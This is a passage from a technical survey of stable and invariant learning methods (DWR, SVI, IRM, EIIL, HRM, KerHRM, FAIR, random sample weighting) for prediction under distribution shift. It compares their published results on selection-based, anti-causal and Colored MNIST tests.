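More covariates also make the task harder. With 40 covariates at r = 1.5, the coefficient error for V is 0.606 for DWR and 0.661 for least squares, so the weights hardly reduce it. DWR's stability error rises to 0.073 but is still about half that of least squares (0.138). Adding covariates at a fixed r also changes the spurious correlation, so these results don't isolate the effect of the number of covariates.

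Lasso and ridge regression do slightly worse than least squares. At r = 1.7, their average errors are 0.516 and 0.527, against 0.514 for least squares. Kuang and colleagues explain that lasso keeps only some of the covariates, which worsens the problem of omitted terms. They required positive penalties, so neither method could reduce to least squares.

DWR has higher error than least squares when the test bias rate is above about 1.3, and clearly lower error when it is below −1.3. The higher error is unavoidable because least squares picks the linear model with the lowest squared error on the training distribution, so with enough data no other linear model can beat it in a test environment with the same distribution. DWR gives up this advantage to protect against a reversal of the bias.

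Whether leaving out V is worthwhile depends on how often the sign reverses. With the excess errors from the Gaussian example in the previous section, the model without V is better on average only if more than about one environment in six has a reversed sign. In the usual test grid, half of the environments have a reversed sign.

The same pattern appears in the air pollution data. Kuang and colleagues trained on one US state and measured how much the average weather in each other state differed from the training state's. DWR did worse than the baselines in states with similar weather and better in states with very different weather. Nobody deliberately reversed a correlation in these data, so this is some evidence that the trade-off exists outside synthetic tests.

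### Attempts to reduce the variance

**Balanced subsampling.** *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* (Kuang et al.) replaces the weights with a small subset of the training data. The method is for binary covariates and borrows from fractional factorial design, a way of planning experiments that keeps the effects of different factors separate. With ten covariates, it uses a template of 128 of the 1,024 possible combinations, arranged so that any four covariates take each of their 16 joint values exactly eight times. For each row of the template, the algorithm looks for one training point with the same covariates. If every row has a match, each covariate in the subset is uncorrelated with every other covariate and with every product of two or three others, so the method can handle the product example on which DWR fails.

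A perfect match is unlikely under strong selection. The experiment uses 2,000 training points at r = 2 and omits the term S₁S₂. With the experiment's coefficients, about half of the 1,024 combinations would be missing from a typical training set. The algorithm therefore tries different assignments of covariates to template columns and keeps the subset with the least remaining dependence. In 50 repeats, the subsampled regression estimated the coefficients more accurately than least squares and an earlier weighting method that balances only pairs of covariates, and its predictions were more stable. The earlier method removed the correlation between V and S but not the correlation between V and the omitted product. Subsampling removed both. However, it leaves at most 128 of the 2,000 points for the regression.

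**Sparse variable independence.** Removing V's influence requires only that V be independent of S. DWR and SRDO also break up the correlations within S, which is unnecessary and, if these are strong, expensive. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* tries to avoid this. Its method, SVI, alternates between two steps. The first computes DWR weights. The second fits a model to the weighted data with a penalty on the number of covariates it uses, and gives each covariate a score μ between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that it is stable. The next round multiplies the covariance of covariates i and j in the DWR objective by

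1 − μᵢμⱼ.

If both covariates look stable, this factor is close to zero and the weights do little to reduce their correlation. At the end, SVI keeps the covariates with high scores and fits a new model to them. A theorem supports using the penalty. If the correlations between S and V are weak enough, lasso picks the right covariates with a probability approaching 1 as the sample grows, even with an omitted nonlinear term. The weights therefore only need to weaken these correlations. The theorem assumes that the omitted term is bounded and uncorrelated with the linear part, and it does not cover the alternating procedure.

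The experiments used strongly correlated stable covariates and a training bias rate of 2.5.

| Method | Average error, n = 1,000 | Stability error, n = 1,000 | Average error, n = 2,000 | Stability error, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.435 | 0.084 | 0.428 | 0.084 |
| DWR | 0.586 | 0.043 | 0.421 | 0.027 |
| SRDO | 0.601 | 0.040 | 0.433 | 0.035 |
| SVI | 0.356 | 0.020 | 0.357 | 0.013 |

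With 1,000 points, DWR and SRDO halve the stability error of least squares, but their average errors are more than a third higher. Their stability mostly reflects errors that are high in every environment. DWR's effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of the actual sample size. SVI does better on both measures, and a one-round version reaches an average error of 0.374 with 1,000 points. Most of the improvement therefore comes from selecting covariates and refitting without weights, and a smaller part comes from leaving the correlations within S intact.

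For nonlinear targets, the paper uses SRDO weights without alternation, because there is no obvious way to exempt particular pairs from the shuffling step. With 25,000 points at r = 2.2, the average error was 0.498 for a plain neural network, 0.469 for SRDO and 0.126 for the nonlinear version of SVI.

**Sample weight averaging.** Yu and colleagues run each existing algorithm ten times from different random starting points and average the resulting weights. They prove that, under certain conditions, the valid solutions form a convex set, so the average of several solutions is also valid. Averaging K sets of weights leaves the bias unchanged and divides the variance by K, apart from a term that depends on how similar the sets are. They saw almost no further gain beyond ten sets.

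Their linear experiments cover six combinations of sample size, bias rate and correlation. Plain DWR had a higher average error than least squares in five of them. Averaging the weights reduced DWR's error in all six, but it was still higher than that of least squares in three. With 1,000 points, r = 2.1 and a correlation of 0.9 between stable covariates, averaging lowered DWR's average error from 0.600 to 0.507, while least squares had 0.393. Even with 15,000 points, DWR only roughly matched least squares, with an error of 0.391 without averaging and 0.375 with it, against 0.382. SVI with averaged weights had a lower error than least squares in five of the six settings. The exception was the hardest setting, where the unstable covariates were also strongly correlated and SVI had an error of 0.653 against 0.602.

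Averaging helped more in nonlinear settings. With 25,000 points at r = 2.2, it reduced SRDO's average error from 0.469 to 0.201 and SVI's from 0.126 to 0.121. Many of the baseline figures in this part match those in the SVI paper to the third decimal, so the two papers should not count as independent replications.

These results look worse for DWR than the 2020 results, probably because of the correlations within S. In the 2020 data, neighbouring stable covariates correlate at only 0.24, so there was little correlation to remove. Tests that compare reweighting methods should therefore vary the correlation within S as well as the bias rate.

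**Weighting for one covariate at a time.** *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (Fröhlich, Durst and Behr, 2025) computes separate weights for each target covariate instead of using a single set. The weights make the target independent of the other covariates. The method uses them for one training step, then computes new weights for the next target. In a random forest, which averages many decision trees, each possible split gets weights for the covariate it would split on. In a neural network, each small batch of training data gets weights for a covariate that is currently important in the model.

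They aim to measure which covariates matter, and they give an example of how correlation can mislead such measures. The target is the sum of two covariates plus noise, and three other covariates have no effect. If the two real causes correlate with each other at 0.5 but with the other three at 0.8, a standard random forest assigns the highest importance to the three irrelevant covariates. In simulations, the local weights consistently improved the importance scores. They also often improved prediction when the distribution changed, and accuracy stayed similar on data like the training data. The simulations did not use the selection-based tests described here, so their scores cannot be compared with those of DWR or SVI.

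### Choosing hyperparameters

All these methods have settings, such as how strongly to decorrelate or how large the weights may get. Researchers usually try several values and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. If the test environments are supposed to be unknown, the held-out data must come from the training environment, where using V improves prediction. Validation would then favor keeping V, as in the Gaussian example. With enough data and a full range of settings, this tuning would tend to select no decorrelation.

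The SVI paper tuned all methods on data from the training bias rate, and Yu and colleagues split their validation data from the training data. This respects the premise that only one training environment is available, but it may put methods like DWR at a disadvantage. Kuang and colleagues report cross-validation over a grid from 0.01 to 100 for each of DWR's four settings. They also plot the average and stability errors against the decorrelation strength, which an analyst could not do without access to the test environments. Both errors fall until the strength reaches 10 and then rise slightly.

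Weighted validation is one possible solution. *Importance-weighted cross-validation* multiplies each held-out error by a density ratio, so that the average estimates the error under another distribution. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) addresses the related problem of how strongly to weight the training data by combining regressions that range from ordinary least squares to full density-ratio weighting. Such methods require a known target distribution or a sample from it. In a single-environment test, the analyst could use the shuffled covariates of SRDO as the target, but the large weights would then cause problems in validation as well as in training.

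Alternatively, the analyst can choose the settings without looking at prediction error. Fröhlich and colleagues use a minimum effective sample size as their tuning parameter, and raising it favours accurate prediction over thorough decorrelation. For DWR, an analyst could fix a minimum in advance, say 30% of the sample, and use the strongest decorrelation that keeps the effective sample size at or above it. The 30% is arbitrary, but choosing it uses no information about the test environments, and the analyst can report results for several values.

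Validation data from other environments make the problem easier but change the test. If an analyst has data at r = 1.7 and r = −1.7, comparing the two is enough to identify V, and even least squares would do well once the analyst drops the covariates whose removal lowers the error in the second set. Any baseline should then have the same data. In the air pollution experiment, Kuang and colleagues trained on State 1, validated on States 1 to 4 and tested on all ten states, so only the last six were new to the tuned models.

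## Tests with several training environments

When the training data has two bias rates, V relates to Y differently in the two parts of the data, which is evidence that V is unstable. A method that knows or can infer which points belong to which part can therefore drop V without making the covariates independent. But if a linear model is misspecified, its best coefficients on S also differ between bias rates, so a strict invariance requirement can exclude S along with V.

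### What a second environment can exclude

Liu and colleagues define the invariance set of a group of environments as all the functions Φ(X) that are invariant across that group. A function that is invariant over all possible environments is also invariant over the few in the training data. The invariance set of the training environments therefore includes every such function, but it may also include functions that are not invariant over all environments.

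In their example of cats and dogs, described earlier, comparing two training environments exposes the signature as unstable but not the background. Those two environments are mixtures of four pure ones:

| Environment | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | in water, signed Irma | on grass, signed Eric |
| 2 | on grass, signed Eric | in water, signed Irma |
| 3 | in water, signed Eric | on grass, signed Irma |
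| 4 | on grass, signed Irma | in water, signed Eric |

One mixture takes 90% of its pictures from environment 1 and 10% from environment 2, and the other takes 90% from environment 3 and 10% from environment 4. If the four environments were kept separate, the background would fail the test too, because every cat is in water in environment 1 and none is in environment 2. The learner could therefore exclude the background by dividing its existing pictures more finely. A third mixture with 90% of its cats in water would add pictures without excluding the background.

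The definition excludes V only as a predictor on its own, which leaves a gap for selection-based tests. Under covariate-based selection, P(Y|S, V) is the same in every environment, so S and V together belong to the invariance set however many bias rates the training data contain. Since S and V together carry no more information about Y than S does, a method needs another reason to prefer S, such as a penalty on the number of covariates. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) restricts its theory to causal graphs in which the label generates the unstable features. It cites earlier work showing that invariance alone does not remove unstable features that share a hidden cause with the stable ones.

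### IRM, EIIL and HRM

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, splits a model into a representation φ(X) and a predictor w on top of it. It looks for a representation for which one and the same w has the lowest loss in every training environment. V on its own fails, because the best way to predict from V depends on the bias rate. This nested problem is hard to solve, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and minimises

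Σₑ { Lₑ(φ) + λ × [derivative of Lₑ(wφ) with respect to w, at w = 1]² },

where Lₑ is the average loss in environment e. With squared error, the derivative is zero when Eₑ[(φ(X) − Y)φ(X)] = 0. Multiplying all the predictions by a constant would then not improve them in environment e. IRM has to know which environment each point comes from.

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) does without these labels:

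1. Take a reference model that relies on V.
2. Give each training point a share in each of two environments, and choose the shares that make the reference model's IRM penalty as large as possible.
3. Train IRM on the resulting environments.

Heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM), Liu and colleagues' method, alternates between finding environments and finding stable covariates. It keeps a set Ψ of covariates currently classified as unstable, which initially contains all covariates.

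1. Fit several regressions of Y on Ψ at once, and assign each point to one of them with a probability that depends on how well that regression predicts the point's Y. Each regression defines an environment.
2. On these environments, fit a model and a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each covariate. The objective is the average loss, plus λ times the variance of the loss gradient between environments, plus a penalty on the number of covariates that the mask lets through.
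3. Put the covariates that the mask blocks into Ψ and return to step 1.

Clustering on Ψ alone should separate the environments better than clustering on everything, because S relates to Y the same way in all of them, which makes them look alike. Liu and colleagues have no proof that the clustering converges.

### Results on selection data

Liu and colleagues' main selection experiment uses covariate-based selection and a linear model that omits S₁S₂S₃. Of the 2,000 training points, 95% come from r = 1.9 and 5% from r = −1.1. Five of the ten covariates are unstable, and selection acts on one of these. Five of the ten test environments have positive bias rates and five have negative ones, with magnitudes up to 3. Only IRM received the true environment labels. The comparison also includes distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimises the worst error over all distributions close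 to the training distribution.

| Method | Average error | Stability error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.510 | 0.108 | 0.608 |
| DRO | 0.512 | 0.111 | 0.625 |
| EIIL | 0.507 | 0.102 | 0.613 |
| IRM, with labels | 0.456 | 0.015 | 0.472 |
| HRM, one pass | 0.488 | 0.078 | 0.577 |
| HRM | 0.449 | 0.010 | 0.465 |

HRM does slightly better than IRM, without using environment labels. About a third of its reduction in average error comes from the first pass through its steps, and the rest comes from repeating them. When the main bias rate goes from 1.5 to 2.3, ERM's average error rises from 0.476 to 0.532, while HRM's stays at 0.447.

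Extra data from the main environment make ERM worse. The test has three versions, with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 points. In each, 100 points come from the environment with r = −1.1, so their share falls from 10% to 2.5%. ERM's average error rises from 0.477 to 0.547, while the average errors of IRM and HRM stay near 0.45.

HRM's tiny stability error is partly due to the choice of test environments. In these data, P(S) is the same at r and −r, and the spread of f(S) changes little once |r| exceeds about 1.5. A misspecified model that ignores V therefore has nearly the same error in every test environment. HRM's stability error would probably have been larger if the test grid had included weaker bias rates.

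### When S and V come mixed together

HRM's mask can drop V only if V has columns of its own. In *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, Liu and colleagues apply a random rotation to the covariates, so every input column mixes S and V. Their method, KerHRM, replaces the columns with neural tangent features, the gradients of a network's output with respect to its parameters at the start of training. For a wide network, training is close to linear regression on these features. KerHRM keeps the strongest 10 to 25 components, finds an invariant direction among them, and trains the network to follow that direction. It then removes the direction from the features and clusters the points again on what remains.

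The rotation raised HRM's average error by 18% to 23%, depending on the training bias rate r. At r = 1.9, HRM's error rose from 3.90 to 4.80, while KerHRM's fell from 3.66 to 3.38 and ERM's from 5.44 to 5.29. Without the rotation, HRM beat KerHRM at r = 1.5 (3.63 against 4.11).

These scores, from the test whose selection rule uses the realised Y, support a narrower conclusion than those of the first experiment. Noise accounts for only about 0.09 of the mean squared errors, so no method came close to fitting f(S). All six test environments have negative bias rates, between −2.9 and −1.9. A model that gave V a negative weight would do well in all of them, so a low average error does not prove that a method ignores V.

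Liu and colleagues also tested how the difference between training environments affects test accuracy. In a classification task, V agreed with the label for 90% of points in one training environment, for 70%, 75% or 80% in the other, and for 10% in the test data. As the second environment became more like the first, IRM's test accuracy fell from 61% to 54% and then to 40%, which is worse than guessing. KerHRM's stayed between 69% and 72%.

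### Why misspecification makes S look unstable

Selection on the covariates leaves P(Y|S) alone but moves P(S), and the best linear approximation to a curved function depends on where the points lie. In the Gaussian example of the section on misspecification, Y is L + G plus noise, the model omits G, and selection favours points with V close to L + G, more strictly the larger κ is. After selection, the best slope for predicting Y from L alone is

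1 / (1 + τ²κ/(1 + κ)), where τ² = 0.5 is the variance of G.

The slope falls from 1 at κ = 0 to 0.8 at κ = 1 and 0.71 at κ = 4, because stricter selection strengthens the negative correlation between L and G.

We can see the effect on invariant learning in two training environments much like those in HRM's experiment. The larger one, with 95% of the points, has κ = 4 and a correlation of 0.83 between V and L + G. The smaller one has κ = 0.25 and a correlation of −0.23. When the model uses only L, the best slope is 0.71 in the larger environment and 0.91 in the smaller, so no nonzero multiple of L satisfies IRMv1's condition in both. When the model can also use V, the condition gives two quadratic equations in the two weights, and their only nonzero solution is 0.57L + 0.41V. An infinitely strong IRMv1 penalty therefore makes the model use V.

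The table compares this solution with others, assuming unlimited data. The test environments have κ = 4 and either sign. The excess error is the mean squared error minus the noise variance.

| Method | Weight on L | Weight on V | Excess error, same sign | Excess error, reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the pooled points | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 1.03 |
| ERM, environments weighted equally | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
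| IRMv1, infinite λ | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| HRM's step 2, λ = 1 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HRM's step 2, infinite λ | 1.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Best use of L alone | 0.71 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Giving the two environments equal weight is enough to remove most of the reliance on V. IRM's objective does this because it adds up the average loss of each environment, whereas ERM pools the points. Part of IRM's lead over ERM in Liu and colleagues' experiment may therefore come from counting the 100 minority points as heavily as the other 1,900. An ERM baseline with the same weights would show how large that part is.

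HRM's penalty works better in this example. If the mask blocks V, V's gradient no longer counts towards the penalty, and at λ = 1 this is enough to make blocking V the best choice. But the penalty is zero whenever the gradients are equal across environments, even if the gradients themselves are not zero, and for L they are equal at a weight of 1.5. A very large λ gives exactly that weight, and the resulting predictions in the test environments are worse than always predicting zero. Liu and colleagues prove that this step finds the maximal invariant predictor, but their proof assumes that the gradients do not vary if P(Y|Φ) is fixed. This holds for a model that can represent f(S), but not for the linear model in their experiment.

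Sampling noise causes the same problem even without misspecification. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) took three environments in which the exact form of IRMv1 finds the right predictor and shifted their probabilities by at most 0.005, about as much as sampling noise might. After the shift, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the condition. In practice, λ has to be large enough to discourage the use of V but small enough to allow some variation in S, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

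A tester can avoid the problem by pairing r with −r. If V is symmetric around zero at each value of S, the two environments have the same P(S), so any model of S alone has the same best coefficients in both. With κ = 4 and both signs in the Gaussian example, 0.71L is the only nonzero linear predictor that meets IRMv1's condition. The two environments should differ in size, because even pooled ERM gives V no weight when they have equal numbers of points. With 95% of the points in one environment, pooled ERM gives V a weight of 0.55, so the test can distinguish it from a method that ignores V. Where S causes V or V causes S, the symmetry fails, and the tester would have to keep P(S) the same across environments by normalizing the selection rule within each value of S, as described earlier.

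### How many environments are enough

Published answers to how many training environments are needed range from two to more than the number of unstable features. The main difference between them is what the learner is allowed to do with the covariates.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a classification problem in which the label generates both the stable and the unstable features, with Gaussian noise. The mean of the unstable features, given the label, differs between environments. For linear models and unlimited data, they prove that the optimal IRM solution ignores the unstable features if and only if there are more environments than unstable feature dimensions. Otherwise, some weighted sum of the unstable features has the same best coefficient in every training environment. The weights must satisfy one linear equation per environment,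 with one unknown per unstable dimension, so they exist if there are at least as many unstable dimensions as environments and the means are linearly independent. Adding this sum to the stable features lowers the training loss, so the optimal IRM solution includes it.

HRM's experiment has five unstable covariates, which by that count should require more than two environments, but selection acts on only one of them, and the other four have no relation to Y in any environment. When Liu and colleagues selected on three covariates at the same bias rate, the stability errors of IRM and HRM stayed below 0.015. The three play identical roles in the selection rule, so only their sum helps predict Y, which leaves one unstable dimension to exclude. Selecting on all five raised both stability errors to about 0.06, which this argument does not explain. A harder test would give each covariate its own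 bias rate.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result. They construct a model that matches the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. In high dimensions, its IRM penalty is so small that detecting it would take an enormous sample. Data from test environments far enough from all the training environments fall almost entirely where the model behaves like ERM.

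More environments do not help if the practical penalty captures the wrong condition. Kamath and colleagues reduce the problem to two binary features. One agrees with the label for 90% of points everywhere, and the other agrees for 80% and 75% in the two training environments but for 10% in the test environment. The original IRM, with no restriction on w, uses only the stable feature and has a test loss of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for IRMv1 with an infinite penalty. The model is not misspecified, since φ can be any function of the two features. However, two extra predictors that use the unstable feature also satisfy the IRMv1 constraint, and IRMv1 selects one of them because it has the lowest training loss. It still selects that predictor after adding any number of environments in which the unstable feature agrees with the label for more than 72% of points.

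For the original IRM, Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two environments are enough if the data take finitely many values and the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter that distinguishes the environments. The binary selection rule of 2018 meets these conditions, because each probability is a ratio of two linear functions of r, for r between 0 and 1. Almost any two bias rates therefore give the same invariance set as all bias rates together. The theorem does not cover the usual rule for continuous data, because that rule has one formula for positive r and another for negative r, and because the theorem requires a whole range of training environments for such data.

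The most favourable result comes from Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*. Their method, FAIR, compares a candidate model g with the best possible predictor from the same covariates in each environment. Its penalty is proportional to

Σₑ Eₑ[(g(X) − Eₑ(Y | the covariates that g uses))²].

To estimate it, a second model for each environment looks for patterns in g's residuals, using only the covariates that g uses. Gu and colleagues show that two environments are generally enough. This is compatible with Rosenfeld and colleagues' count because FAIR can only keep or drop whole covariates, so it cannot form the special weighted sum that their proof relies on.

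FAIR's guarantee assumes that the model class contains f(S), so it does not cover the misspecified tests. If g is linear and the second models are flexible, the penalty is positive in every environment because g lacks the term g(S), even if g uses only S. If both are linear, a predictor that uses only S still has a positive penalty whenever the best slope on S differs between environments. If the class does contain f(S), ERM already ignores V under covariate-based selection, given enough data. FAIR is more useful when V is informative about Y at a given S and the mean of Y given S stays fixed across environments. The binary example of label-based selection meets these conditions, because P(Y = 1 | S = 1) was 0.8 at every bias rate.

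### Environments inferred from the data

EIIL and HRM both use the realised Y to assign points to environments. This assignment selects on the label, so it can change P(Y|S).

A majority/minority split suits label-based data but can make a strict penalty reject S in covariate-based data, as the binary example shows. The majority contains the points where V agrees with Y, and the minority contains the rest. Chen and colleagues describe EIIL's split in these terms. In the data left by the covariate-based rule, the majority has 180 points with S = 1 and Y = 1 and 5 with S = 1 and Y = 0, while the minority has 20 and 45. P(Y = 1 | S = 1) is therefore 97% in the majority and 31% in the minority, so a strict penalty would reject S. In the label-based data, the corresponding counts are 180 and 45 in the majority and 20 and 5 in the minority, so the probability is 80% in both.

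This may be why EIIL hardly improved on ERM in HRM's selection experiment. It cannot be the whole explanation, because EIIL also did little better than ERM in KerHRM's label-based regression test, and HRM did well on covariate-based data even though its clusters also depend on Y.

Chen and colleagues derive two conditions that inferred groups must meet if the label generates the unstable features. First, any function of the unstable features that relates to the label in the same way in every group must be useless for predicting the label. Second, all groups must have the same proportions of labels. They show that a majority/minority split can violate both conditions when there are several unstable features. They instead group the points by a reference model's prediction, so that this prediction is independent of the label within each group, then reweight each group to balance the labels.

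Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), some of whom developed HRM, write in *Enhancing Distributional Stability among Sub-populations* that neither the properties of inferred environments nor the kind of invariance they produce has a clear justification. Instead of requiring invariance, they measure how far P(Y|Φ) can move, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, within any sub-population that makes up at least a share α₀ of the data. This measure can mislead when the target is noisy, because a sub-population may consist of points with unusual noise. In environment A of the earlier binary example, the points where Y differs from S make up 20% of the data. With α₀ = 0.2, the measure is ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 for S and ln(1/0.26) = 1.35 for V, so V counts as more stable. The method minimises this measure together with the training loss, so any preference for S has to come from the training loss.

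### Environments made by random weights

Another approach needs neither environment labels nor a mixture of sources. *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting* (He, Shen and colleagues) weights the points of a single data set by random functions of the covariates, and each weighted version serves as an environment. Like covariate-based selection, the weights do not depend on Y, so they leave P(Y|S, V) unchanged. At every training step, the method draws new weight functions, computes the loss in each simulated environment, adds an invariance penalty like that of IRM or HRM, and updates the model.

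This can work only if the random weights disturb V's coefficient more than S's. He and colleagues prove that they do, for one stable and one unstable covariate, under two conditions. The weights must leave the variances and the covariance of S and V unchanged, and the weighted average of S × g(S) must vary less than that of V × g(S). The second condition does nearly all the work. Once the first one holds, and with both covariates scaled to variance 1, the difference between the variances of the two coefficients is

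Var(b_V) − Var(b_S) = [Var(E_w(V g(S))) − Var(E_w(S g(S)))] / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between S and V. The conclusion is therefore equivalent to the second condition, and whether that holds depends on the data.

It does not hold in the Gaussian example. When G is a function of S₂ and S₃, swapping S₁ and −V leaves the distribution of the selected data unchanged, because the selection rule depends only on S₁ − V + G and both covariates have variance 1 in the pool. If the distribution of the random weights is also symmetric between the two covariates and between signs, the coefficients on S₁ and V vary equally, and an invariance penalty cannot distinguish between them.

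The experiments of He and colleagues lack this symmetry because each unstable covariate is a weighted sum of two stable ones plus noise. A small random neural network generates the omitted term, and selection acts on two unstable covariates. Every method trains on 1,000 points from one bias rate and is tested at ten bias rates, both positive and negative, with absolute values from 1.5 to 3.5. The errors below are mean squared errors for training at r = 2.

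| Method | Average error | Stability error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.577 | 0.442 | 1.153 |
| DWR | 0.517 | 0.330 | 0.920 |
| HRM | 0.504 | 0.079 | 0.666 |
| EIIL | 0.476 | 0.084 | 0.644 |
| Random weights, IRM-style penalty | 0.423 | 0.075 | 0.591 |

Random weighting also had the lowest average error at r = 3 and in nearly all the other settings. With the strongest omitted term, EIIL had slightly lower stability and worst-case errors than random weighting. HRM and EIIL were at a disadvantage throughout, because they search for several sources in data that have only one. Even so, both were more stable than ERM, usually by a wide margin, except in one setting with 20 covariates, where EIIL was no more stable. The clusters they found cannot be true environments, so the gain must come either from splitting the data in a way that makes V's coefficient vary or from the penalty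 itself. A control that used the same penalty but divided the points at random, independently of X and Y, would help to separate these two explanations.

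## Other ways to build in a spurious correlation

Selection produces a correlation between V and Y by removing points from a pool. A tester can also add the correlation directly, by computing V from the target, by letting a hidden variable influence both, or by recolouring or recomposing images. These methods discard no data and can leave S unchanged. But in most of them V helps to predict Y even when S is known, so ERM relies on V for a different reason than in a covariate-based selection test.

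The table assumes that, before any selection, V is irrelevant to Y at a given S. It also assumes that in the last three rows the tester changes only how V arises.

| Construction | What stays fixed | What moves | Does V help once S is known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate-based selection | Y given S and V | S, and V given S | No |
| Label-based selection | Nothing in general | Usually Y given S as well | Yes, if Y is noisy |
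| V generated from Y | S and Y jointly | V given Y | Yes, if Y is noisy |
| Hidden common cause of V and Y | S and Y jointly | V given the hidden cause | Yes |
| Recoloured or composed images | S and Y jointly | V given the label | Only if the label is noisy |

### Generating V from the target

In an anti-causal construction, V is an effect of Y, as a symptom is an effect of a disease. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a small example with one covariate of each kind:

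S = noise with variance σ²

Y = S + noise with variance σ²

V = Y + noise with variance 1

S and V are then two imperfect measurements of Y, one with error variance σ² and the other with error variance 1. The best prediction weights each by the inverse of its error variance:

E(Y | S, V) = [1/(1 + σ²)] × S + [σ²/(1 + σ²)] × V.

In the two training environments σ² is 10 and 20, so V gets a weight of 0.91 in one and 0.95 in the other. A linear regression represents this function exactly, so the model is correctly specified, yet ERM still relies almost entirely on V, however much data it has. A regression on S alone has a coefficient of 1 in both environments, which is the regularity an invariant method should find.

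Minimising the largest error over the training environments does not help here. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, the solution is a stationary point of some weighted sum of the environments' errors. Any such weighting of these two environments gives V a large coefficient.

Changing σ² alters the distribution of S and the spread of Y around S, but not the mean of Y given S. For a cleaner comparison, a tester can change only the third line, for instance to V = −Y + noise, which keeps P(S) and P(Y|S) identical across environments.

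Liu and colleagues also ran the methods from their selection experiment on anti-causal data. They generated each unstable covariate as a multiple of Y plus noise. They set the standard deviation of this noise to 0.2, 0.5 and 1 for the three training environments, and to between 3 and 15 for the seven test environments. The correlation between V and Y is therefore weaker in the test data but never reverses. The distribution of S also changes, because the noise level depends on which of several Gaussian clusters S comes from, and the environments mix these clusters differently.

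These are the errors with nine stable covariates and one unstable one:

| Method | First training environment | First test environment | Last test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.290 | 0.419 | 0.689 |
| DRO | 0.289 | 0.428 | 0.739 |
| EIIL | 0.075 | 0.485 | 1.884 |
| IRM, with labels | 0.306 | 0.328 | 0.392 |
| HRM, one pass | 1.060 | 1.130 | 1.430 |
| HRM | 0.317 | 0.318 | 0.320 |

EIIL roughly matched ERM under selection, but here its error in the last environment is almost three times that of ERM. Its training error was 0.075, which no model of S alone could reach because of the noise in Y, so EIIL must have used V to recover part of that noise. This increased its error when V itself became noisy. At a noise level of 15, a weight of just 0.02 on V adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.3.

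A single pass of HRM beat ERM in the selection experiment but did worse than ERM in every environment here. With five stable and five unstable covariates, however, it beat ERM in all seven test environments. The errors in the last of these were 0.980 for ERM, 3.512 for EIIL, 0.504 for IRM and 0.335 for HRM.

The rankings depend on the test, but these two experiments cannot isolate the effect of how the spurious correlation is built, because they also differ in other ways. The anti-causal experiment has three training environments instead of two, and its omitted product term has a coefficient of 0.1 instead of 1. Its test environments also weaken the spurious correlation, whereas the selection test reverses it.

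### Colored MNIST

The best-known anti-causal test uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label Y.
3. Copy Y to a colour code, and flip the code with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
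4. Colour the image red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The shape of the digit predicts Y correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Colour predicts Y correctly 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test data.

Colour predicts the label so well in training because step 3 bases it on the label after step 2 has added noise. Suppose an image shows a 7, which points to label 1, in the colour that points to label 0. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, calculate that the probability of label 1 is 25% in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time, 43% where colour is right 80% of the time, and 96% in the test environment. In both training environments, the best guess therefore follows the colour whenever colour and shape disagree. An ideal model with unlimited data would make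 this guess, and would be right 85% of the time on training data with equal shares of the two environments, but 10% of the time on the test data.

In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, ERM came close to that ideal model, with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. A training accuracy above 85% suggests that the network memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. ERM on greyscale images, which have no colour to use, reached 73.5% and 73.0%.

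Only the link between colour and label differs between the Colored MNIST environments, which makes the test easier for some other methods. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a method could also succeed by giving its representation the same distribution in every environment for each label. Such a method would fail if the mix of digits changed too, but Colored MNIST can't distinguish it from a method that looks for a stable P(Y|S).

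In the KerHRM paper, Liu and colleagues use a smaller version with 2,500 images per environment and 20% label noise. They choose each method's settings without looking at the test data.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.5% | 10.6% |
| HRM | 83.5% | 28.2% |
| KerHRM, one pass | 80.2% | 29.6% |
| DRO | 64.4% | 41.9% |
| IRM, with labels | 76.6% | 46.8% |
| EIIL | 77.7% | 54.2% |
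| KerHRM | 65.4% | 64.8% |
| Ideal use of the digit alone | 80.0% | 80.0% |

EIIL now comes second, ahead of IRM, even though IRM had the true environment labels. This may be because EIIL's majority/minority split does not make S look unstable here, as it can in covariate-based data. HRM does poorly, as expected when no input column contains only colour.

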